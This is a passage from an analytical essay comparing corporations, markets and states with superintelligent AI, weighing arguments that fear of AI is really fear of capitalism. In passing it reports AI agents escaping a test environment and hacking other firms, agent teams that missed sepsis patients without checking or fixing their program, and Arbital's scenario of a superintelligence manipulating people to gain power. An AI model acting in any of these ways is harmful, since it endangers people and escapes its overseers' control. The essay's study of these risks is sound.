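A theory of domination is too broad if it counts every strong constraint that nobody can argue with. It would count the weather, since a hurricane can destroy Marta's home and a drought can leave her unable to afford food. But the weather dominates people only in a metaphorical sense, because calling something domination is a complaint against other people. A theory that counts every hardship also makes domination unavoidable, and there is little point in objecting to what nobody can avoid. Philosophers call this problem "cheap domination".

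The best reply is that people make markets and could change them. Laws determine who owns what, which contracts courts will enforce and whether money can cross a border, and those laws could be different. *Liberal Freedom* (2022) similarly argues that how a constraint arose matters less than whether it makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do and whether humans can remove it.

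This is enough to separate markets from hurricanes, but not to show that markets dominate anyone. People made the English language, and it constrains anyone who wants a job in London, but it does not dominate them. It is also not enough that people can remove something, since they eradicated smallpox through vaccination, and smallpox did not dominate anyone. The reply needs something like Jaarte's further conditions, that the constraint threatens basic liberties and comes from people with much more power than its victims.

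With those conditions added, the tax case is a fairly convincing example of domination, or of something equally objectionable. Jaarte doesn't mind if sceptics call it "quasi-domination". Marta's case is less clear. She would have a strong complaint if a rich country left her to choose between the warehouse and hunger, but mainly against the legislators who could give her another choice, and legislators are ordinary agents.

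### What this means for machines

If only agents can dominate, a superintelligence could be a master in a way no market can. It could have aims, notice that someone was getting in its way, and act against that person in particular. Software already sets workloads and cuts hours for some warehouse and delivery workers, who usually can't contest its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be mastery without a dominating agent. But executives chose the software and can replace it, so Pettit could still say that the company is the master. A superintelligence that answered to nobody would have no such people behind it.

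Kulveit and colleagues describe many AI systems displacing people without coordinating. This case is harder for Pettit, because no single system need be powerful enough to rule. He would have to say that the displaced people had lost their influence, and perhaps their livelihoods, without being dominated by anyone. Jaarte's theory could count the systems as a diffuse collective, provided that each had its own aims and people could not make them take human interests into account. The displacement would then be wrong in one of the same ways as capital flight, although voters can still restrict the movement of capital.

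Under Jaarte's theory, a single benevolent superintelligence would dominate people, for the reason Sparrow gives, but a million benevolent machines, each too weak to do much alone, would not, because they would have no disposition to do harm. This is odd, because people might be just as helpless if the million machines stopped being benevolent.

The reply to the weather objection also faces a problem with superintelligence. If a constraint matters only while people can remove it, a machine would stop counting as a threat to freedom once nobody could switch it off. Defenders of the reply can avoid this by also asking whether people could have prevented the constraint. By that standard, a superintelligence that people chose to build would never be like the weather, however powerful it became.

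## Whether institutions are superhumanly intelligent

Even if companies and states dominate people, they may not be more intelligent than the people they dominate. Many kings dominated people far abler than themselves, and Pettit's conditions for domination don't mention intelligence. The claim that people already live under greater *intelligences* is therefore a separate one. If it is true, people's centuries of experience under these rulers are some evidence about life under a superintelligence. That evidence is much weaker if the rulers were only richer and better armed.

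### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a system could far exceed human minds:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

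According to AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, a large company comes closest to collective superintelligence. It can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be divided into tasks small enough for one person. No existing company meets Bostrom's definition, which requires a system much more powerful than present human groups, but a company could still be far more capable than any one person.

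Companies are much further from the other two forms. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. AISafety.info also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. This is plausible, though nobody can test it and Einstein relied on a geometry that mathematicians had been developing for sixty years. The physicists could have divided up the calculations, but one of them would still have needed to come up with the idea behind them.

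### Airliners and board games

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sorts tasks by how well they can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear, and they only need to agree on where the parts meet.

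In Go, the value of a move depends on the whole board and on the plan behind it. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could find its strongest player but would probably not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who discussed and voted on each move over the internet. They had up to 18 hours per move, and help from chess programs and four young expert advisers. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

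The World played far better than its average voter could have. One adviser, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a running analysis of everyone's suggestions and the refutations people had found, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 54th, they couldn't tell which adviser to believe, and they chose the losing move she recommended over one from another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, that would have held the draw.

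Later crowds have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, another world champion, beat nearly 70,000 players, according to The Independent. In 2025, however, more than 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in 32 moves, and Carlsen said they had played "very, very sound chess" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Three games are not many, but they suggest that a well-organised crowd can roughly match the best individual without surpassing them. A chess program on an ordinary phone would beat both the crowds and the champions.

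Arbital's Go example depends on its date, because in 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. So a company can build a quality of thought that it can't get by hiring people. But the program was the superhuman player, and DeepMind's staff could not have played as well by pooling their own ideas.

### What it costs to think together

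Part of the trouble with large groups is arithmetic. In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair needs 15 minutes a week to keep up with each other's work.

| People | Pairs | Hours of talk per person per week | Links if everyone but the head has one boss |
|---|---|---|---|
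| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 24.75 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 249.75 | 999 |

A thousand people couldn't all keep up with one another in a 168-hour week. A hierarchy needs far fewer connections between people, but each manager can pass on only a summary. An engineer's doubt about a part may have to go through four managers, any of whom can leave it out. Farrell describes the same kind of information loss on a larger scale in large institutions.

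Adding people also can't speed up steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and 90 weeks of the work can be shared out while the other 10 cannot. Ten people would need 10 + 90/10 = 19 weeks, a hundred would need 10.9, and no number of people could finish in under 10. A single mind working twenty times as fast would finish in five weeks, unless it had to wait for a physical process, such as concrete setting. This is why Arbital writes that speed "does not parallelize" and that a company has no basic speed advantage over its own staff.

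### Forecasts, strategy and self-improvement

A group could still be wiser than its members if it made good use of what they know. Arbital's standard for forecasts is efficiency, which roughly means that nobody can tell in advance which way they will be wrong. The share price of a large company comes close to this standard, but the company's own judgement does not. When a company does something foolish, its share price often falls because investors can see the mistake.

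An internal prediction market might help a company make better forecasts. Staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship by June. If a contract that pays $1 for a "yes" trades at 30 cents, the traders put the chance at about 30%. Arbital notes that extremely few companies have set up such markets, and suggests this may be because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. There are more mundane explanations too, such as the staff time a market takes up, but a company determined to reach its goals would at least want to find out whether better forecasts were worth the effort.

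Nobody has found a comparable way to combine people's judgement about strategy. According to Arbital, companies usually plan less well than their smartest employee could, and often less well than their chief executive seems able to. Arbital gives no measurements, and the claim is hard to test because people often learn only afterwards which employee was right. The World had the same problem with Bacrot. It is safer to say that people can generally understand a company's plans, since some person thought of them, while a superintelligence might use tactics that no human has ever imagined.

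Companies are also bad at making themselves more intelligent. They run almost entirely on human brains, which they can't redesign. They can reorganise, but according to Arbital this tends to bog them down in internal rules. That is too harsh, since bookkeeping, telephones and spreadsheets all made organisations much more capable. But none of these inventions set off a rapid series of further improvements in a company's intelligence, as some people expect to happen with an AI that can rewrite its own algorithms. AI developers are becoming an exception, since AI now does part of their research.

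### What no single mind could do

Markets and science are the best case for calling institutions superhuman. Hayek's tin market coordinates thousands of firms in a way no planner has the knowledge to match.

Scientists working together have done comparable things. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the original proof took about 100 mathematicians and more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Richard Brauer set out a central part of the strategy in 1954, and others worked on it for decades. It is hard to believe that anyone could have produced the whole proof alone.

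If intelligence is just the ability to solve problems, then markets and science are superhumanly intelligent at solving some of them. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in nearly every field, and these systems are much better at some problems than others. A market can find the best use for the last tonne of tin, but the pottery market in Staffordshire offered no way to decide to stop employing children. Science does better, because scientists can argue about what to do next. Even so, while the community behind those 500 articles accumulated more good ideas than one person could have, each step had to be something a person could think of.

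Another reply is that intelligence matters less than power. Kasparov could outplay 50,000 people at chess, but when he led a protest in Moscow in 2007, the authorities didn't have to outthink him to jail him for five days. He left Russia in 2013. Institutions have money, police and thousands of people who will carry out instructions, and people subject to that power have little reason to care how intelligent the institutions are.

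This seems right as an account of why institutions can dominate people. It is less helpful for predicting what a superintelligence could do, because institutions check one another's power. A company has to deal with rivals of its own size, governments, trading partners and the public, and Arbital points out that all of these consist of people who think as fast and as well as the company's staff. Managers also face this pressure personally. If they had a rival's chief executive murdered, their company might profit, but they would risk prison for only part of the gain.

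A system much more intelligent than everyone else might not face an even contest of this sort. Arbital suggests that such a system could overcome an initial lack of resources by manipulating people or inventing new technology, and so rejects the inference that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than companies. Nobody has seen this tried at that level of intelligence, so it is uncertain how far intelligence can make up for a lack of money and machinery. But a superintelligence that a large company built and put to work would start with access to much of what the company owns.

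### Organisations made of AI agents

So far the comparison has been between an organisation of people and a single machine. Developers now also run organisations made up entirely of AI agents, and these organisations have some of the strengths and weaknesses of both.

Axiom, an AI mathematics company, used such teams to check the classification of finite simple groups. Over 24 days in 2026, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The result has about 43.1 million lines. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many small ones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a problem in one published argument that the new proof avoids by another route.

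This was closer to designing an airliner than to playing Go. People had already found the proof, it came in thousands of separable pieces, and the agents could check each piece by computer. The 24 days can't be compared with the decades mathematicians spent on the classification, because most of that time went into discovering it. The project produced a new result in group theory, but it is mainly evidence of how much work agents can do together.

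AI teams avoid the delays of hiring and training. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. No human firm could take on 999 qualified mathematicians for a day. An earlier team of a few dozen agents took 11 days, but the larger team also had a newer model and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so its size explains only part of the difference.

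A thousand agents can form as many pairs as a thousand people, but Anthropic's agents avoided most pairwise conversation by using a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Early attempts at the first proof had failed when agents lost track of each other's work. Human organisations keep shared records too, but their staff can't read them nearly as fast as agents can.

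Dividing work among AI agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others, in line with Arbital's contrast between airliners and Go. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which can be split into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower.

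The fixed budget put the teams at a disadvantage, because their members had to share what a single agent could use alone, and people often use teams precisely to put more resources into a task. But the later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reports that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent's score on a task passes a certain threshold. So as models improve, some of their work may resemble that of one very able person more than that of a company.

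Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents to find the best size for building web applications. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest in teams of about eight. They take this as the point beyond which the work of coordination begins to outweigh the benefit of adding agents. The total amount of text still rose with every increase in team size, so the smallest team processed the least overall.

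Arbital predicted that a machine could run "perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies of itself". Today's copies are cooperative but not well coordinated. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of well-behaved agents do not necessarily behave as well as one agent alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by comparing single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, with one managing eight programmers.

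In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for at most 14. Staying within the budget therefore meant missing at least half the cases, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

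Programs written by teams of agents missed more patients than those written by a single agent. The gap in cases caught was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 or less with the two weakest.

The researchers attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they noticed. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. Once the researchers allowed for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The AI model that checked the transcripts for these behaviours had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run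 had ended, which may have influenced its judgments. In another task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

These agents had no careers or rivals, so office politics can't explain the failure. They mostly followed their instructions and kept to their own part of the job. Letting them use a group chat or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Similar measures could have helped the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

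AI teams can also produce red tape. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents that spent three hours in the video game Minecraft with instructions to build a thriving civilisation. The agent listed first in their directory became the leader. The agents set up a ration ledger and a permit system, appointed operators, and sent about 5,900 messages. After 22 deaths on the first night, they grew more cautious over time, although agents that died revived immediately and lost only their equipment. The leader eventually told the others to stop exploring and wait in their shelters until someone assigned them a task. This was a single run, and the agents may have copied habits from the human writing they learned from, but no person had told them to form a bureaucracy.

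## The argument that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism

Some people who accept that companies already behave like the AI that people fear conclude that such AI is nothing to worry about. The best-known source of this displacement argument is Ted Chiang's 2017 BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*.

### Chiang's strawberry picker

Chiang begins with an example from Elon Musk. Someone builds an AI to pick strawberries, and it keeps redesigning itself to do the job better. Eventually it works out that it could pick the most by destroying civilisation and covering the earth in strawberry fields. This is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with fruit, and Chiang thinks most people would find it absurd. He wants to know why so many technologists don't. His answer runs roughly as follows:

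1. The AI in such stories pursues one goal without limit and never steps back to ask whether this is a good idea. It lacks what psychologists call insight.
2. "Superintelligence" is so vague that we could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that proves theorems all day.
3. So something other than evidence must explain why technologists imagine the strawberry picker.
4. They already know organisations that act like it. Technology companies try to grow exponentially, destroy their rivals and escape outside control, and capitalism doesn't reward managers for asking whether they should.
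5. So technologists have imagined superintelligence in the image of their own companies.
6. Their fear is probably sincere, but it is no sign of a real threat.
7. The power of these companies is real, and we should worry about that instead.

Uber is one of his examples for the fourth step. It wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. For the last step he points to Google, Facebook and Amazon, which avoided antitrust scrutiny because their dominance didn't raise prices for consumers.

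The second step is weak. A kindly genie is an AI whose makers succeeded in giving it the right goal, which worried researchers doubt they can do. A mathematician that cares only about theorems is no safer than the strawberry picker. A commenter on Slate Star Codex wrote that if he were the mathematician and had enough power, he would remodel your atoms into part of his brain to prove better theorems. Chiang's argument is stronger if he means that nobody had shown that a superintelligence would have a single unlimited goal. Today's AI models don't obviously have one.

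The first step assumes that a clever enough machine would notice that its plan is bad. But the machine would have to judge the plan by some goal, and if it values only strawberries, covering the world with strawberry fields is a good plan. In Chiang's own account, insight doesn't restrain companies, so it needn't restrain a machine. He accepts that the people in charge of companies are presumably capable of insight, but complains that capitalism gives them no reward for using it.

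### Whether the fear is projection

Steps 3 to 5 amount to a diagnosis of projection, in which people attribute their own faults to something else. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex in 2018 that he is very reluctant to make this diagnosis even in patients he has met. In his example of a typical mistake, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself, and the husband turns out to be abusing them.

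He also thinks people can find such resemblances anywhere. In his deliberately silly example, Einstein was a superstar who helped physics departments suck up money from the humanities, and this led him to imagine black holes, stars that suck up everything around them. Black holes exist despite this resemblance.

The history doesn't fit Chiang's explanation well either. Alexander notes that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology magnates did. Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, the year before Facebook was founded, and Wiener was warning about learning machines in 1950. A defender of Chiang could reply that all these people lived under capitalism, but by that reasoning projection would explain every fear that Chiang or anyone else in a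 capitalist country has.

The origin of a belief can still matter. Someone who worries about AI only because Musk does has a reason to worry less if they learn that Musk is describing himself. But this only removes Musk's testimony and does not affect the argument about machines and their goals. Alexander's parallel is that Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, but the film industry's record of sexual harassment is not evidence about the climate.

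Alexander has another objection to treating the likeness as evidence against the danger. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, and stars are, if anything, evidence that fusion works. Nobody would conclude that stars are the *real* fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one.

### What Chiang could see in 2017

Arbital names two mistakes people make when comparing superintelligences to corporations. The first, "precedented therefore harmless", is inferring that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than corporations. Chiang doesn't make this mistake, since he thinks corporations are dangerous. The second, "derailing", is calling corporations the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

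Chiang discusses probability in only a few lines. He mentions AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. It didn't worry him, partly because its techniques were no use for physical tasks. A robot that could walk into your kitchen and scramble eggs was still a long way off.

These remarks were reasonable for the AI of 2017, but we can't learn much from them about later AI. The leading models of 2026 learned mainly from text, and they can do harm without hands. For example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other firms this year.

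Chiang made a more careful case in a 2021 essay, which Olsen describes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He examined the idea of an intelligence explosion, an endless chain of programs that each build a smarter successor, and found it less plausible the more he looked at its assumptions. METR has since found that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Programs now help to design their successors, though this isn't an intelligence explosion.

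In the interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein, Ted Chiang said that software was still simpler than an amoeba. He expected it to reach the level of an ant, then a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee, before it approached human intelligence. AI has not developed in that order. Agents have written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it remains unclear whether any software can suffer, which was Chiang's main concern in that passage. Anyone who repeats his 2017 conclusion now needs new reasons to think superintelligence is improbable.

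### Reading the essay as a criticism of companies

Several commenters on Slate Star Codex defended Chiang. One, komponisto, took him to be arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. On this reading, the essay uses AI to examine companies and implies nothing about AI itself.

Most of the text supports this reading. It is largely about lending, advertising, monopoly and regulation, and it ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, though not to abandon it completely. But Chiang also writes that the fears reflect technologists' inability to think of moderation as a virtue, and that we don't need to worry about DeepMind. He wouldn't need either claim if AI were only a lens. The headline that Alexander quotes, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", goes further, but an editor may have written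 it.

The defence therefore saves the criticism of companies, which never depended on the claims about AI, but it gives up the displacement argument.

### What people would still fear in Denmark

The most quoted version of the argument comes from the Klein interview, where Chiang said that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine the whole world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care, perhaps free college and some kind of basic income. He thought they would fear new technology much less in that world, because most of the worry is that corporations will use it to cut costs and lay people off.

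The argument is persuasive about unemployment. A cashier whose rent and health care are secure has much less to lose from a self-service till. But a strawberry-picking AI built in Copenhagen would be as dangerous as one built in California if it had the same goal and abilities. Chiang spoke only of "most fears", and he may be right about most of them, but the fear of extinction is one of the exceptions.

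The Danish world might also be safer because companies with less to gain from being first might spend longer on testing. The AI company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 said that competition stops their employers from slowing down alone. If they are right, capitalism is one of the causes of the danger from AI, and people who fear capitalism have more reason to fear AI.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, quote Chiang's remark and try to sort AI's problems into these two kinds. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The same software allows both, so Sanders and Schneier attribute the choice to market incentives. But a model that mixes up facts has a technological problem whoever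 owns it. They also describe Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions developed with licensed data and hydropower, to show that AI development doesn't have to serve private profit.

Some problems belong in both groups. Sanders and Schneier report that the major models flatter people far more than humans do, and they blame developers for training the models to please users. A public owner might have no motive to do this, but its engineers would still have to work out how to train a model that doesn't flatter and how to give a very powerful model a safe goal.

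The strength of a country's safety net doesn't fully explain its attitudes to AI either. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, notes that Chinese public opinion is considerably more favourable to AI than American opinion, although China's welfare state is far less generous than Denmark's. He attributes this difference to Americans' long experience of freedom, though there are other possible explanations. Conti also thinks that redistributing income or transferring control of AI would do little to reduce some of the harm AI already does. In his view, chatbots that imitate human personalities unsettle people, and presumably a publicly owned one would too.

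### An obedient machine

Chiang's later New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), compares AI to management consultants. Executives who want to do something unpopular can hire McKinsey and then say they were following expert advice. They can now say they were following an algorithm, even though they commissioned it.

Schneier's blog post *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes the passage most relevant to the displacement argument. Chiang argues that even an entirely obedient AI that repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions could easily cause as much harm as McKinsey has. He adds that building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions wouldn't help, because most companies would prefer one that puts shareholder value first.

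This is a much better argument than the one from 2017, because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology or on how capable AI becomes. An AI that does exactly what a chief executive wants can still be badly aligned with the interests of the workers it replaces. Chiang is too pessimistic about the remedy, though. Companies would often prefer to sell cheaper and more dangerous products, and safety laws stop many of them. A law could also require AI systems to refuse certain requests.

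In a line from *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* quoted on the blog werd.io, Chiang again chooses between dangers, writing that the doomsday scenario is corporations with AI destroying the environment and the working class, not a machine turning the planet into paperclips. His example of the obedient machine can't support that choice, because he only assumed the machine was obedient. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

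By 2025 he was also complaining that the profit motive keeps some tools from being built. In *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he told Erickson (2025) that machine learning could serve scientists as the electron microscope does, by showing them patterns they can't otherwise see. But nobody makes a billion dollars selling electron microscopes, so companies that have spent billions on AI need a product for everyone.

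### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

A related claim is that warnings about catastrophe distract from the harm that AI already does. In 2017, Chiang considered a cynical version of this claim, in which Google and Facebook spread the fear to distract people from how they sell user data. He rejected it because, if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg would have been expected to issue the loudest warnings, but he was rather complacent.

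Others make the claim without alleging a plot. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to talk about the actual risks of AI today and stop talking about doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news items about existential risks, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all the items would be written similarly.

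The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
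| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits Chiang's remark about "most fears" quite well, at least for fears of losing a job.

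But these people rated each kind of harm separately, so they could give both a 10. A legislative committee has limited time, so working on one bill can leave less time for another. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage, and the experiments didn't test whether the warnings affect lobbying, research funding or what legislators work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats these institutional questions as open.

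Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine a version of the claim that does concern institutions. According to it, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
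- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

These are a few examples, not a systematic count of bills or budgets. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk. Executives such as Amodei now ask for binding laws, so the complaint about self-regulation fits them less well. The complaint about dominance may fit better, since the head of an AI company has proposed a prominent plan for regulating such companies.

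Even proof that warnings about AI distract legislators would only be a reason for legislators to divide their time differently. It wouldn't show that the warnings are false, since one real danger can distract people from another.

### Doctorow and the AI bubble

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow is probably the most prominent current defender of the displacement argument. On his blog, Pluralistic, he replied to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that he too is terrified of artificial lifeforms that have slipped out of our control, but that the ones he fears already exist and are called "limited liability corporations". Doctorow is making the same comparison as Stross, in a more alarming tone.

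Doctorow's 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, is mostly about work. In his terms, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist the machine. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, agrees and adds that talk of an uncontrollable monster draws attention away from the people who create and deploy AI. But we can call AI uncontrollable and still hold those people responsible, just as a man who lets a tiger loose in a town is responsible for what it does even though he can't control it.

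In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Doctorow describes AI as an ordinary technology, like a plugin for a word processor. He thinks critics who call it extraordinary help its makers raise money, because investors will pay more for a share in something godlike. He may well be right about that, but a warning that helps companies raise money can still be correct. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it. This is a good reason to distrust the prophets, but many people who fear superintelligence want nobody to build it.

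Doctorow also relies on a forecast. He argues on Pluralistic that many urgent-seeming questions about AI are distractions, because AI companies are losing enormous sums and have no path to profitability. But bankruptcy wouldn't delete a company's models or make anyone forget how to train them, and whoever bought its computers cheaply could continue the work.

His account of why investors like AI also fits badly with the word "plugin". In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he says AI lets the owners of capital use money in place of expertise, so a company no longer has to persuade the only pharmacologist who understands some narrow field to work for it. If AI can really do this, it deprives experts of a lasting source of power, which no word-processor plugin has done. In the Salon interview, he suggests that AI may be unable to do the work and that salesmen only have to convince bosses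 that it can. In that case, many people will lose their jobs for nothing, but their employers will eventually need them back. These two possibilities call for different responses, and his claim that AI is ordinary fits only the possibility that AI can't do the work.

### People's own work as an alien power

*Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a 2026 essay in Compact, gives a Marxist explanation of the fear. Marx used the term "commodity fetishism" for the mistake of seeing a relation between people as a thing with a life of its own. The essay argues that people make this mistake about large language models, which are products of human labour and link their users to the people who wrote the training text.

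The essay's main evidence is a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, on the "Singularity", a change he thought comparable to the rise of human life on earth. Vinge described four ways it could happen. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. Only the first leaves people out. It became the standard version, which the essay explains by calling it the "most fetishized" of the four.

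A simpler explanation is that computers have improved much faster than brains. But that doesn't explain why the machine version was already so popular before language models existed, so the essay may be partly right about that early appeal. Still, a model's human origin doesn't settle whether it can act. A company also consists of relations between people, and List makes a reasonable case that some companies are agents. Seeing through a fetish doesn't remove its power either, since a weaver who has read Marx and understands where the price of cloth comes from still has to accept that price.

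### Why only capitalism?

The comparison also fits states and planned economies. A Slate Star Codex commenter called Nornagest found the comparison insightful at first, then realised that singling out corporations takes a lot of motivated reasoning. Another commenter suggested that the real superintelligent AI might be a one-party dictatorship building a digital totalitarian state. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted two rivers to grow more cotton, and the Aral Sea, then the fourth-largest lake in the world, lost most of its water. This closely resembles Musk's strawberry fields, though it made no money for shareholders.

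Chiang could answer that the incentives of private American companies matter most to how AI turns out, because they were building the most advanced AI when he wrote and still are. That is a good reason to write about those incentives, but it doesn't show that fear of AI is fear of capitalism. A fisherman on the Aral Sea could have feared a machine that pursued its target too literally even if he had never dealt with a private company.

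## The argument that people have lived with such powers before

The Soviet planners who drained the Aral Sea ruined many lives around it, but most of humanity never noticed and the planners are long gone. The precedent argument finds some reassurance about AI in histories like this. It runs roughly as follows:

1. States, companies and markets are artificial powers that can do far more than any person.
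2. People have lived with them for centuries, have mostly become richer and safer, and have kept them at least partly under control.
3. Advanced AI is another power of the same sort.
4. So people can probably manage AI by similar means.

The writers who supply most of the history are more worried than this outline suggests.

### The First Singularity

Runciman thinks something comparable to Vinge's Singularity has already happened. During what he calls the First Singularity, modern states and corporations spread across the world, economies grew after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled.

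The Roman Empire and the Catholic Church were also large, powerful and long-lived, so Runciman has to explain why they didn't have the same effect. He argues that modern states and corporations are replicable. Nobody could set up a second Rome elsewhere, but the modern design works with very different people in very different places. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous but have little else in common. An organisation that works regardless of who is in it resembles a machine, which is why he thinks modern states have more in common with AI than with ancient Rome.

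States and companies spread by copying, as software does, which makes them a better precedent for AI. But it also makes the precedent less comforting, because an AI system can be copied completely, whereas companies copy one another only loosely.

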